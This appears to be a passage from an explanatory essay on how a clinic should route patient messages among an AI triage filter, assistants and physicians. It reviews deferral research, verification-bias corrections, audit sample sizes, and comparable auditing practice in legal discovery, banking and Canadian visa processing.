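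The researchers trained one neural network to predict where doctors would disagree and another to predict where the algorithm would be wrong. Ranking the images by actual error rates instead of predicted ones improved the results considerably. They concluded that predicting errors better might help more than making the algorithm slightly more accurate. Even a crude ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty beat using only doctors or only the algorithm.

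They also considered what happens if people regard an algorithm's mistake as worse than a doctor's. The ranking identified a group of images, 44% of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors, so no penalty for its mistakes, however large, would be a reason to keep those images for doctors. A service would still need to check this on new patients, since the algorithm could make errors on images outside the test set.

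### Choosing among several experts

A clinic has more than two kinds of reviewer, and recent research addresses how to choose among several. One difficulty is that the total cost jumps whenever the system moves a case from one expert to another, so standard training methods can't minimise it directly. Researchers therefore train the system on a smoother substitute and try to prove that this leads to good assignments.

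Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) proved two main kinds of guarantee for several experts, under certain assumptions. The first is that training will find a perfect assignment rule if one exists among those the system can learn. The second limits how far the assignments can be from the best available ones, given how well the system does on the substitute objective used in training. Some of their results cover a classifier that is already fixed, as is usual for a clinic that has bought its filter. The guarantees take the costs of each expert's errors as given, so if the clinic's records overstate how much assistants catch, the system will learn the wrong assignments.

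Training by the standard method also requires every expert's answer on every training case, or 3,000 readings for 1,000 messages and three tiers. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, present a method that consults at most one expert per case. It picks an expert at random and asks for an answer mainly when the assignment rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. It was about as accurate as the standard method with fewer than 40% of the queries. But the experts were simulated, each always right about one category and guessing on the rest, and the researchers already knew the correct answer to every case. A clinic would have to establish which of its training messages were serious before using this method.

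The system may also send almost no cases to an expert who is best at only a few. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulated three experts who covered 70%, 20% and 10% of a set of images. On the hardest set, an existing method sent the third expert 0.04% of the images. The paper's own method, which requires more confidence before choosing the dominant expert, sent 10.07%. Overall error fell only from 34.9% to 33.7%, and on easier sets the existing method neglected the third expert much less.

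A clinic's pharmacist might be the best reviewer for a small group of messages about drug interactions. If the system sends all of these messages to physicians instead, average accuracy will barely fall, so managers may not notice the harm to patients with dangerous interactions.

Montreuil and colleagues' system chooses both an expert and what to show that expert, such as a relevant document, and counts the cost of obtaining it. Suppose that showing an assistant the patient's medical history costs 1 and raises the assistant's catch rate on case B from 20% to 65%. The expected loss falls to 7, so the total is 8. A physician without the history has an expected loss of 4 and costs an extra 5, for a total of 9, so the assistant with the history is cheaper. The physician might also do better with the history, so the clinic would have to compare that option too.

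### When the physicians have a backlog

So far a physician's review has cost a fixed 5 more than an assistant's. But if 40 messages are already waiting, sending one more to the physicians also delays other patients. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for this delay. It sends a question to an expert if the expected cost of a language model's error exceeds the combined cost of the review and the extra waiting it causes.

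Suppose each waiting message costs the clinic 0.1 per time step, and the physicians finish one message every two steps on average. Adding a message to a queue of 40 then raises the total cost of waiting by about 8, even if nothing else arrives. With this waiting cost included, a physician's review of case B costs about 13 more than an assistant's but saves only 12, so B goes to the assistant.

This makes economic sense, but patients who write on busy days are no less ill. A clinic could limit the effect by reserving some physician time for subtle messages. If the backlog recurs every Monday, the clinic needs more physicians that day.

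Saketos and colleagues tried the method on medical exam questions and found that allowing for the queue made no difference when the experts could keep up, but a large difference when they could not. They assume the experts are always right, so their model understates the misses that would remain in a real clinic.

*When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a different pipeline, in which AI systems produce work and people must approve all of it. An AI "judge" can check the work first and send apparent failures back to be redone. In the paper's main example, 30% of the work is wrong, and the judge rejects 10% of the correct work and accepts 20% of the incorrect work. The share of correct work reaching the human reviewers rises from 70% to about 91%, but more than a fifth of the work the judge sends back was correct.

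The best use of the judge depends on how many human reviewers there are:

| Human reviewers | Best use of the judge |
|---|---|
| Up to about 6 | Check everything |
| About 6 to 7 | Check as much as the judge has capacity for, and send the rest straight to people |
| About 7 to 10 | Check less, even though the judge has spare capacity |
| 10 or more | Don't use the judge |

When there are few human reviewers, the automated judge saves them time. With more reviewers, the AI systems producing the work become the bottleneck, and every correct piece the judge sends back uses capacity those systems could have spent on new work. Ten reviewers can check everything themselves.

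The best choice of tasks for the judge can reverse in the same way. Lin and Zhang compare one type of task on which the judge is strict with another on which it is lenient. When human reviewers are scarce, the judge should concentrate on the tasks where it is strict, because what it approves there is more likely to be correct. When the AI systems are the bottleneck, it should concentrate on the tasks where it is lenient, because it wastes less of their work there.

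This model would suit a clinic where software drafts replies and a clinician approves each one. It fits the routing of patients' messages less well, because it assumes that every piece of work eventually reaches a person and that people make no mistakes. It aims to maximise the amount of finished work and doesn't account for misses. The useful lesson is that whether to use a filter depends on the number of reviewers as well as the filter's accuracy, so an organisation that hires or loses reviewers should reconsider what its filter does.

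### The MIT fact-checking experiment

Most researchers in this area assume that reviewers' error rates stay the same whatever the designer does. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) drops that assumption and allows reviewers' effort to depend on what the AI tells them and which cases they receive.

The researchers first asked 1,501 people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person saw an AI model's estimate of the probability that a statement was true and could look things up. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the model's answer would have been no better than chance. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had accepted the model's answer. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the model rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

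From these results, the researchers worked out which arrangements should do best, and tested five of them on a new group.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see a simplified, three-level estimate | 72.5% |
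| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without an estimate | 68.9% |

The AI model alone would have scored 73.3%. Dividing the statements between the model and people therefore scored higher than having either judge all of them. Showing people the model's estimates for the statements they still had to judge made almost no difference, because those estimates carried little information. The best arrangement also cut the time people spent by more than half.

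The researchers attribute people's reluctance to follow the model mainly to overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. This reluctance is the reverse of the automation bias that many medical experiments found. Reviewers may trust a filter too much or too little, so they should be tested on the actual task before either is assumed.

A clinic can't copy the winning arrangement directly. The experiment counted both kinds of error equally, and about 65% of the statements were true. In the clinic, only 2% of messages are serious, and a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Most of the filter's misses are also among the messages it is confident about, which this arrangement would leave to the software. If each miss counts as a loss of 1,000, the clinic shouldn't automatically close a message with a 2% chance of being serious, even though the filter is 98% confident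 that it isn't.

The method is more useful. Agarwal and colleagues measured how people performed at each level of AI confidence, predicted the results of several designs, and found that every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result. A clinic could do the same with catch rates measured in the assistants' normal queue.

### Error rates for cases that a tier rarely sees

The main obstacle to using the rule is that it requires knowing each tier's error rates on the kinds of cases that tier might receive. The clinic can't estimate these from its ordinary records, for the same reason that it can't estimate the filter's sensitivity from them. Raghu and colleagues could compare errors because several doctors had graded every test image and a group had then agreed on the right answer, but no clinic has its routine messages graded this way.

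A system that learns while in use can still miss where its model is unreliable. The system that Saketos and colleagues describe gets the correct answer only for questions it sends to an expert. If a few lucky early results make the model look reliable on some type of question, the system stops sending that type to experts and can't detect the mistake. To prevent this, the system treats the model as completely unreliable at each confidence level until experts have reviewed enough of its answers to justify more trust.

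A clinic could be equally pessimistic about its assistants and send each type of message to physicians until there is evidence that assistants can handle that type. This would take a lot of physician time at first. The clinic could also have assistants and physicians read the same random sample of non-escalated messages to measure how much each group catches.

The method also does not account for legal limits on who can review a case. It would assign case A to the assistant, but in New York an unlicensed assistant is not allowed to decide whether a patient's chest pain is urgent. The designer has to exclude reviewers who are barred from handling a case before looking for the cheapest one.

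The clinic can at least use the rule to calculate what a legal restriction costs. Sending case A to a physician costs the clinic 2 more than the cheapest choice, or 2,000 for every 1,000 such messages. Someone who wants to relax the restriction could cite that figure, but it depends on the assistants catching 95% of the serious messages like A. If they catch 92%, the restriction saves the clinic money.

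## How large must an audit of the non-escalated cases be, and who should do it?

To learn what its filter and assistants miss, the clinic needs someone better qualified to read a sample of the messages they closed. A tenth of the messages may not be enough. A physician who read a random tenth of the clinic's 7,860 non-escalated messages and made no mistakes would still have about a one in eight chance of finding no misses. The clinic might then conclude that its filter misses nothing, when it actually misses one serious message in ten.

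### Estimating what nobody checked

Verification bias, which makes the filter look more sensitive than it is in the clinic's own records, is also common in medical research. A review of 112 diagnostic studies in major journals found it in 54% of them, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan, and biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers. The other 400 have a normal scan, and biopsies of 40 of them find 5 cancers. Among the people biopsied, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction assumes that cancer is as common in the rest of each group as in those biopsied.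 That gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

For a filter, the correction is

sensitivity = *E* × *a* / (*E* × *a* + *N* × *b*)

where *E* and *N* are the numbers of escalated and non-escalated cases, *a* is the share of the checked escalated cases that are serious, and *b* is the same share for the checked non-escalated cases. Suppose the clinic's physicians check all 2,140 escalated messages and a random 786 of the others, and find 180 and 2 serious ones. The raw figures put the filter's sensitivity at 180 out of 182, or 99%. Scaling the 2 up to 20 gives the true figure, 90%.

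The correction assumes that the checked cases in each group are typical of the unchecked ones, which statisticians call "missing at random". This assumption would fail badly if the clinic used the messages its assistants re-escalated instead of a random sample, because the assistants chose those messages for looking worrying. In the earlier example, the assistants sent up 402 messages, of which 10 were serious. The formula would scale those 10 up to 196 misses and put the filter's sensitivity at 48%.

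Real studies seldom show how far the assumption is wrong. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom had the definitive examination of their arteries. The scan's estimated sensitivity was 97.5% without a correction and 81.9% with Begg and Greenes' method. It was 71% with another method, which allows the choice of patients for that examination to depend on the disease itself.

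The clinic can avoid this uncertainty by letting a computer draw the sample at random. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, recommend reviewing every case that a health-record search algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest. In their simulations, ignoring the sampling overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average. Scaling the sample's results up to all unflagged cases removed nearly all of that error.

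A random sample that contains only a few misses does not help much, because each miss has a large effect on the result. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published study of a human papillomavirus test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one missed case would have cut to 70%.

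### How many messages to read

The chance that an audit finds nothing depends on the share of messages sampled, the auditor's catch rate and the number of misses:

chance of finding none = (1 − share sampled × catch rate)^misses

For a 10% sample and a perfect auditor, this is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. The table also includes weaker auditors. One of them catches 38%, the rate at which the radiologists in an earlier experiment recognised cancers that a first reader had missed.

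| Auditor's catch rate | Chance that a 10% sample reveals no misses | Messages to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 1,090 |
| 80% | 19% | 1,370 |
| 38% | 46% | 2,880 |
| 30% | 54% | 3,640 |

An auditor who catches 80% of misses therefore needs to read fewer than half as many messages as one who catches 38%.

Suppose the audit does find nothing. The clinic can still work out how high the miss rate might be. If a share *p* of the non-escalated messages are serious, a random sample of *n* messages contains none with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest plausible *p*, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives

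*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If an audit of 250 non-escalated messages finds no misses, the clinic can be 95% confident that the miss rate among non-escalated messages is below 1.2%. But 1.2% of 7,860 messages is 94 misses. With 180 serious messages escalated, 94 misses would mean a sensitivity of only 66%, so the clinic can't rule out that the filter misses a third of serious messages. Auditing 1,000 messages without finding a miss lowers the limit to 0.3%, or about 24 misses, which would mean a sensitivity of 88%.

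These limits hold only if the auditor catches every message the filter should have escalated. Otherwise, the clinic should divide them by the fraction the auditor catches. If the auditor catches 30%, finding no misses in 1,000 messages shows only that the miss rate is below about 1%.

Estimating the filter's sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points either way takes even more reading. A perfect auditor would have to read roughly 3,000 of the 7,860 messages. Tang and colleagues show how imprecise a small sample can be. They tested an algorithm that looks for breast cancer recurrences, using patients whose records they had already read in full. It had found 63% of the recurrences within three years. They then repeatedly drew random samples of 125 patients from those the algorithm had marked as free of recurrence, and estimated its sensitivity from each sample. The middle 95% of the estimates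 ran from 45% to 87%. Misses made up 1.7% of the patients marked as free of recurrence, nearly seven times their share at the clinic, so a sample of 125 would give the clinic an even less precise estimate.

### Why a fixed percentage favours large organisations

The strength of an audit depends mainly on how many cases the auditor reads, not on what share of the total they represent. Regulators nevertheless tend to set audits as percentages, such as the tenth of negative smears that American laboratories re-read or the 5–10% of renewals that physicians in Utah would eventually check. The table compares the clinic with a practice a tenth of its size and a hospital network ten times its size, assuming that all three use the same filter and that the auditor makes no mistakes.

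| | Small practice | Clinic | Hospital network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-escalated messages | 786 | 7,860 | 78,600 |
| Misses among them | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Messages in a 10% sample | 79 | 786 | 7,860 |
| Chance of finding no misses | 81% | 12% | Less than one in a billion |
| Highest plausible miss rate if none are found | 3.8% | 0.38% | 0.04% |

All three comply with a 10% rule, but the small practice learns almost nothing from its audit. A patient there is as likely to have an emergency overlooked as a patient of the hospital network, but the practice is much less likely to discover that the filter is failing.

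A rule that required a fixed number of cases would be fairer to patients but harder on small practices. A sample of 1,000 messages is 1.3% of the network's queue but more than the small practice's entire queue. If these are monthly figures, the practice could combine its monthly audits, but at 79 messages a month it would need just over a year to reach 1,000. By then the vendor may well have updated the filter. Practices that use the same version and threshold could reach 1,000 sooner by pooling their results, if their patients are similar.

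### Elusion tests in legal disputes

Lawyers have argued in court about how to audit a filter. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other has properly requested, and a large company may have millions to search. Software ranks them by likely relevance, and lawyers may never read the lowest-ranked ones. To check for relevant documents they missed, they can run an elusion test, which means reading a random sample of the documents they do not plan to hand over. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in which one company had to redo part of its search and then run such a test.

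The elusion rate corresponds to the miss rate among non-escalated cases, and lawyers can misread it in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example in which only 5% of the documents a review discarded were relevant, yet the review had found only 55% of all the relevant documents. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software, so their frankness about the limits of testing it is notable. In another of their examples, reviewers read 1,500 discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones. The best estimate is then that the search found 67% of the relevant documents, but the true figure could plausibly be from 41% to 83%.

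Courts have set detailed rules for these audits. In an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers, the *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia required a sample of the documents marked irrelevant. The sample had to be large enough to estimate, to within 3 percentage points, what share of the relevant documents had been found, but the court capped it at 2,500 documents. The court treated finding 70–80% of the relevant documents as consistent with an adequate search. A clinic could hardly accept missing a quarter of its emergencies, because patients' messages, unlike many relevant documents, don't just repeat what others show.

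*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, says that testing only the discarded documents can still give a misleading result. It recommends also sampling the documents that people have read and classified, because people make mistakes too. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost* describes a case about chicken prices in which the court required a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded. At the clinic, physicians have dismissed 1,960 escalated messages as harmless. If some of those were serious, the filter was right to escalate them, and the clinic's records understate both the filter's sensitivity and the physicians' mistakes.

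### Who should read the sample

The peanut order required a lawyer who knew the requests and the issues in the case. For the clinic, the equivalent is a physician or an experienced triage nurse, not another medical assistant. Experts' work also needs checking. Ahmadia and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. They also describe a 1985 experiment in which lawyers believed their searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had actually found about 20%.

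An auditor who knows that the filter and an assistant both judged a message routine may read it less critically. The courts in both cases therefore had the samples mixed so that the expert could not tell how anyone had classified a document. The clinic could do this by adding 200 escalated messages to the 786 in its sample and removing anything that shows which group a message came from. About 17 of the 200 would be serious, so the auditor would also find serious messages often enough to stay alert. The clinic would need to exclude the 200 added messages when calculating the miss rate.

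Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that, after the blind reading, reviewers see the original decision wherever it differs from theirs and have the chance to change their own. They also recommend logging every change. The log can show whether a reviewer regularly switches to the filter's decision, which would undo the benefit of reading blind.

The clinic can measure the auditor's catch rate by planting messages it knows are serious. Suppose it plants 20 and the auditor recognises 16, or 80%. If the auditor also finds two real misses among the 786 messages, the clinic should estimate 25 misses in the whole queue instead of 20. This adjustment is rough, because 16 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 56% to 94%. The planted messages need to be as hard to recognise as real misses. A staff member asked to invent an emergency will probably write about crushing chest pain, which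 the filter would have escalated. Past misses with the patients' details removed, such as the one about the sore calf, would make a better test.

False alarms can distort the audit even more than oversights. If the auditor wrongly marks 1% of the harmless messages as serious, a sample of 786 will appear to contain about ten misses when only two are real, and the clinic will think its filter misses five times as many serious messages as it does. A second expert should therefore read every message that the auditor marks as serious, which takes little time because there are only about ten.

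Even a skilled reader cannot recognise some misses from the text alone. For the patient with the sore calf, a physician might see in her record that she takes a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of clots, or could ring her and ask whether the leg is swollen.

### Looking where the misses probably are

A simple random sample consists mostly of messages that nobody would worry about. The clinic can find more misses by reading a larger share of the messages that scored just below the threshold or came from patients at risk of serious harm, such as people on chemotherapy.

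Suppose 860 of the non-escalated messages scored just below the threshold and contain 12 of the 20 misses, and the other 7,000 contain the remaining 8. The clinic reads half of the 860 and 5% of the 7,000, or 780 messages in all.

| | Just below the threshold | Lower scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 860 | 7,000 | 7,860 |
| Messages read | 430 | 350 | 780 |
| Misses found, on average | 6 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
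| Weight of each miss found | 2 | 20 | |
| Estimated misses, on average | 12 | 8 | 20 |

A simple random sample of the same size would contain about two misses, a third as many as this one. Counting the misses without weights would badly overstate the miss rate, because this sample contains a disproportionate share of risky messages. Weighting corrects for this. The clinic read one in 20 of the low-scoring messages, so each miss it finds there counts as 20, and the weighted total is right on average.

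However, the estimate is hardly more precise than before. Its standard error falls only from 13.5 misses to 12.8, because each low-scoring miss in the sample still adds 20 to the estimated total. Reading about 27% of the first group and 8% of the second would reduce the standard error to about 11, but to choose those shares the clinic would already need to know roughly where its misses were. Tang and colleagues tried to learn this from a small pilot sample. The error fell by about 4% in simulations with a strong link between risk scores and misses, but did not fall consistently on real patient records. Sampling by risk is a good way to find misses and learn from them, but a clinic that wants to measure its miss rate would do better to read more messages.

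Every message must have some chance of being selected. The calf message scored 0.08, so an audit limited to messages just below the threshold would miss it. The clinic would then learn how often its filter narrowly misjudges a message, but would learn nothing about messages the filter scores far too low.

### A bank that stopped testing

Banks have to look for money laundering, and their software alerts investigators to suspicious transactions. In below-the-line testing, staff examine transactions that fell below the alert threshold. If many turn out to be suspicious, the threshold is too high.

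U.S. Bank ran such tests, which indicated that it was failing to investigate and report large numbers of suspicious transactions. From 2004 it had set its software to produce a fixed number of certain alerts each month instead of alerting whenever the risk was high enough, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018). FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, penalised the bank and found that it had responded to the tests by ending them and keeping the monthly caps. The US Department of Justice noted that the bank had only 32 anti-money-laundering investigators even when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

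FinCEN later also penalised one of the bank's senior risk officers, because subordinates and regulators had warned him that the caps were dangerous. The bank also had too few staff to review even the reduced number of alerts. A department that is already short of staff is unlikely to welcome a test that reveals more work. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), regulators have taken action against institutions that let staffing levels determine their test results.

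The clinic could easily repeat this mistake. Its threshold sends 2,140 messages to physicians, perhaps because that is as many as they can read. If the manager who has to find more physicians also runs the audit, they have a reason to sample fewer messages or judge the misses borderline. The auditor should report to someone else, such as the person responsible for patient safety, and the manager should not be able to cancel the audit on their own.

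### Visitor visas in Canada

Software at Canada's immigration department (IRCC) approves the eligibility of routine visitor visa applications, and an officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. Routine applications include some from people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years (IRCC, *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, 2022). The system sorts every visitor visa application made outside Canada, but it never refuses one or recommends a refusal (IRCC, 2022).

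The audit should therefore look for ineligible people whom the system approved. The officer who receives such an application is unlikely to notice the mistake, because the system has already settled eligibility. IRCC (2023) describes a continuing check on another of the department's triage tools, which relies entirely on rules written by staff. The check tests whether officers reach the same positive eligibility decisions as the tool. This is the right comparison, and it works best when a computer picks the applications at random and the officer decides without seeing the tool's answer.

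Complaints can't replace an audit, because even applicants whom Canada has refused or kept waiting often can't tell whether the software played any part, according to the Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*.

### Working backwards from harm

Smear laboratories re-read a patient's old slides when she develops serious disease, and the clinic can similarly use hospital records to choose which messages to re-read. Suppose 60 of the patients whose messages the filter did not escalate visit an emergency department within a week, and 8 of them had sent one of the 20 missed messages. A physician who read those 60 messages would find one miss in every seven or eight, compared with one in 393 in a random sample.

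This method can also reveal misses that no auditor would recognise from the text. Researchers have long used later events in place of a definitive test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a large study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive examination. For the other 74, the researchers judged the scans by whether evidence of a clot appeared later.

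The same review warns that using a weaker check for negative results makes a test look better than it is. The clinic will not see harm from some of its misses, because the patient recovers, calls an ambulance or goes to a hospital that does not share its records. A patient may also visit an emergency department for a reason unrelated to the message. The clinic should investigate cases followed by an emergency visit separately, because adding them to its random sample would make the filter look much worse than it is.

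### When to lower the threshold or stop

An audit is of little use if the clinic decides only afterwards how many misses are too many. Suppose it agrees in advance to lower the threshold whenever a random sample of 786 messages contains five or more misses. If the filter still catches 90% of serious messages, a perfect auditor will trigger this rule by chance only 4% of the time. If the filter's sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the queue contains 60 misses and the audit will trigger the rule 73% of the time.

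If the auditor catches 80% of misses, the chance of detecting the same fall drops to 53%. If the clinic repeats the audit monthly, the chance that at least one of three audits triggers the rule is about 90%, but the filter will have missed 180 serious messages by the third audit.

The response to an audit should depend on what the filter missed as well as how many cases it missed. The peanut order told the parties to consider how new and important the missed documents were, along with their number. In the clinic, one message about chest pain with a score of 0.01 deserves an immediate investigation, even if the rest of the audit is clean. If the filter misreads a whole category, such as messages that start with an administrative request, the clinic should send all messages in that category to nurses until someone fixes the filter, because lowering the threshold slightly will not help.

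Ahmadia and colleagues advise repeating the audit after any such repair instead of assuming the repair worked. They also say that a new version of the model, new instructions or a different mix of documents may require another audit. A clinic that opens a maternity service or installs an update can't rely on last year's result.

### What the audit costs

An audit uses physicians' time, which the clinic bought the filter to save. If a physician takes two minutes to read a message, the filter saves 262 hours for every 10,000 messages, because physicians no longer read 7,860 of them. The table shows how much of that time the audits described above would take.

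| Messages read | What the clinic gets | Physician hours | Share of the time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | A limit of 1.2% on the miss rate, if there are no misses and the auditor is perfect | 8 | 3% |
| 786 | A 10% sample | 26 | 10% |
| 1,370 | A 95% chance of finding a miss, with an auditor who catches 80% | 46 | 17% |
| 3,000 | The filter's sensitivity to within about 5 points, with a perfect auditor | 100 | 38% |

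The objection has some force against the largest audit. If the physician also opens each patient's record and takes four minutes per message, reading 3,000 messages would take 76% of the time the filter saves that month. Few clinics would do that every month, and they don't need to. A clinic that receives 10,000 messages a month could read 3,000 in the first month and 250 in each of the next eleven. At two minutes each, this takes 192 hours, or about 6% of the time the filter saves in a year. The smaller audits total 2,750 messages, enough for a useful second estimate as long as the filter has not changed.

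Having a physician read 786 messages costs about 4,700 at the earlier prices of 6 per review and 1,000 per miss. If the filter's sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, it would miss 40 more serious messages in every 10,000. Even if the assistants caught half of them, the other 20 would cost the clinic 20,000 a month until someone noticed the drop.
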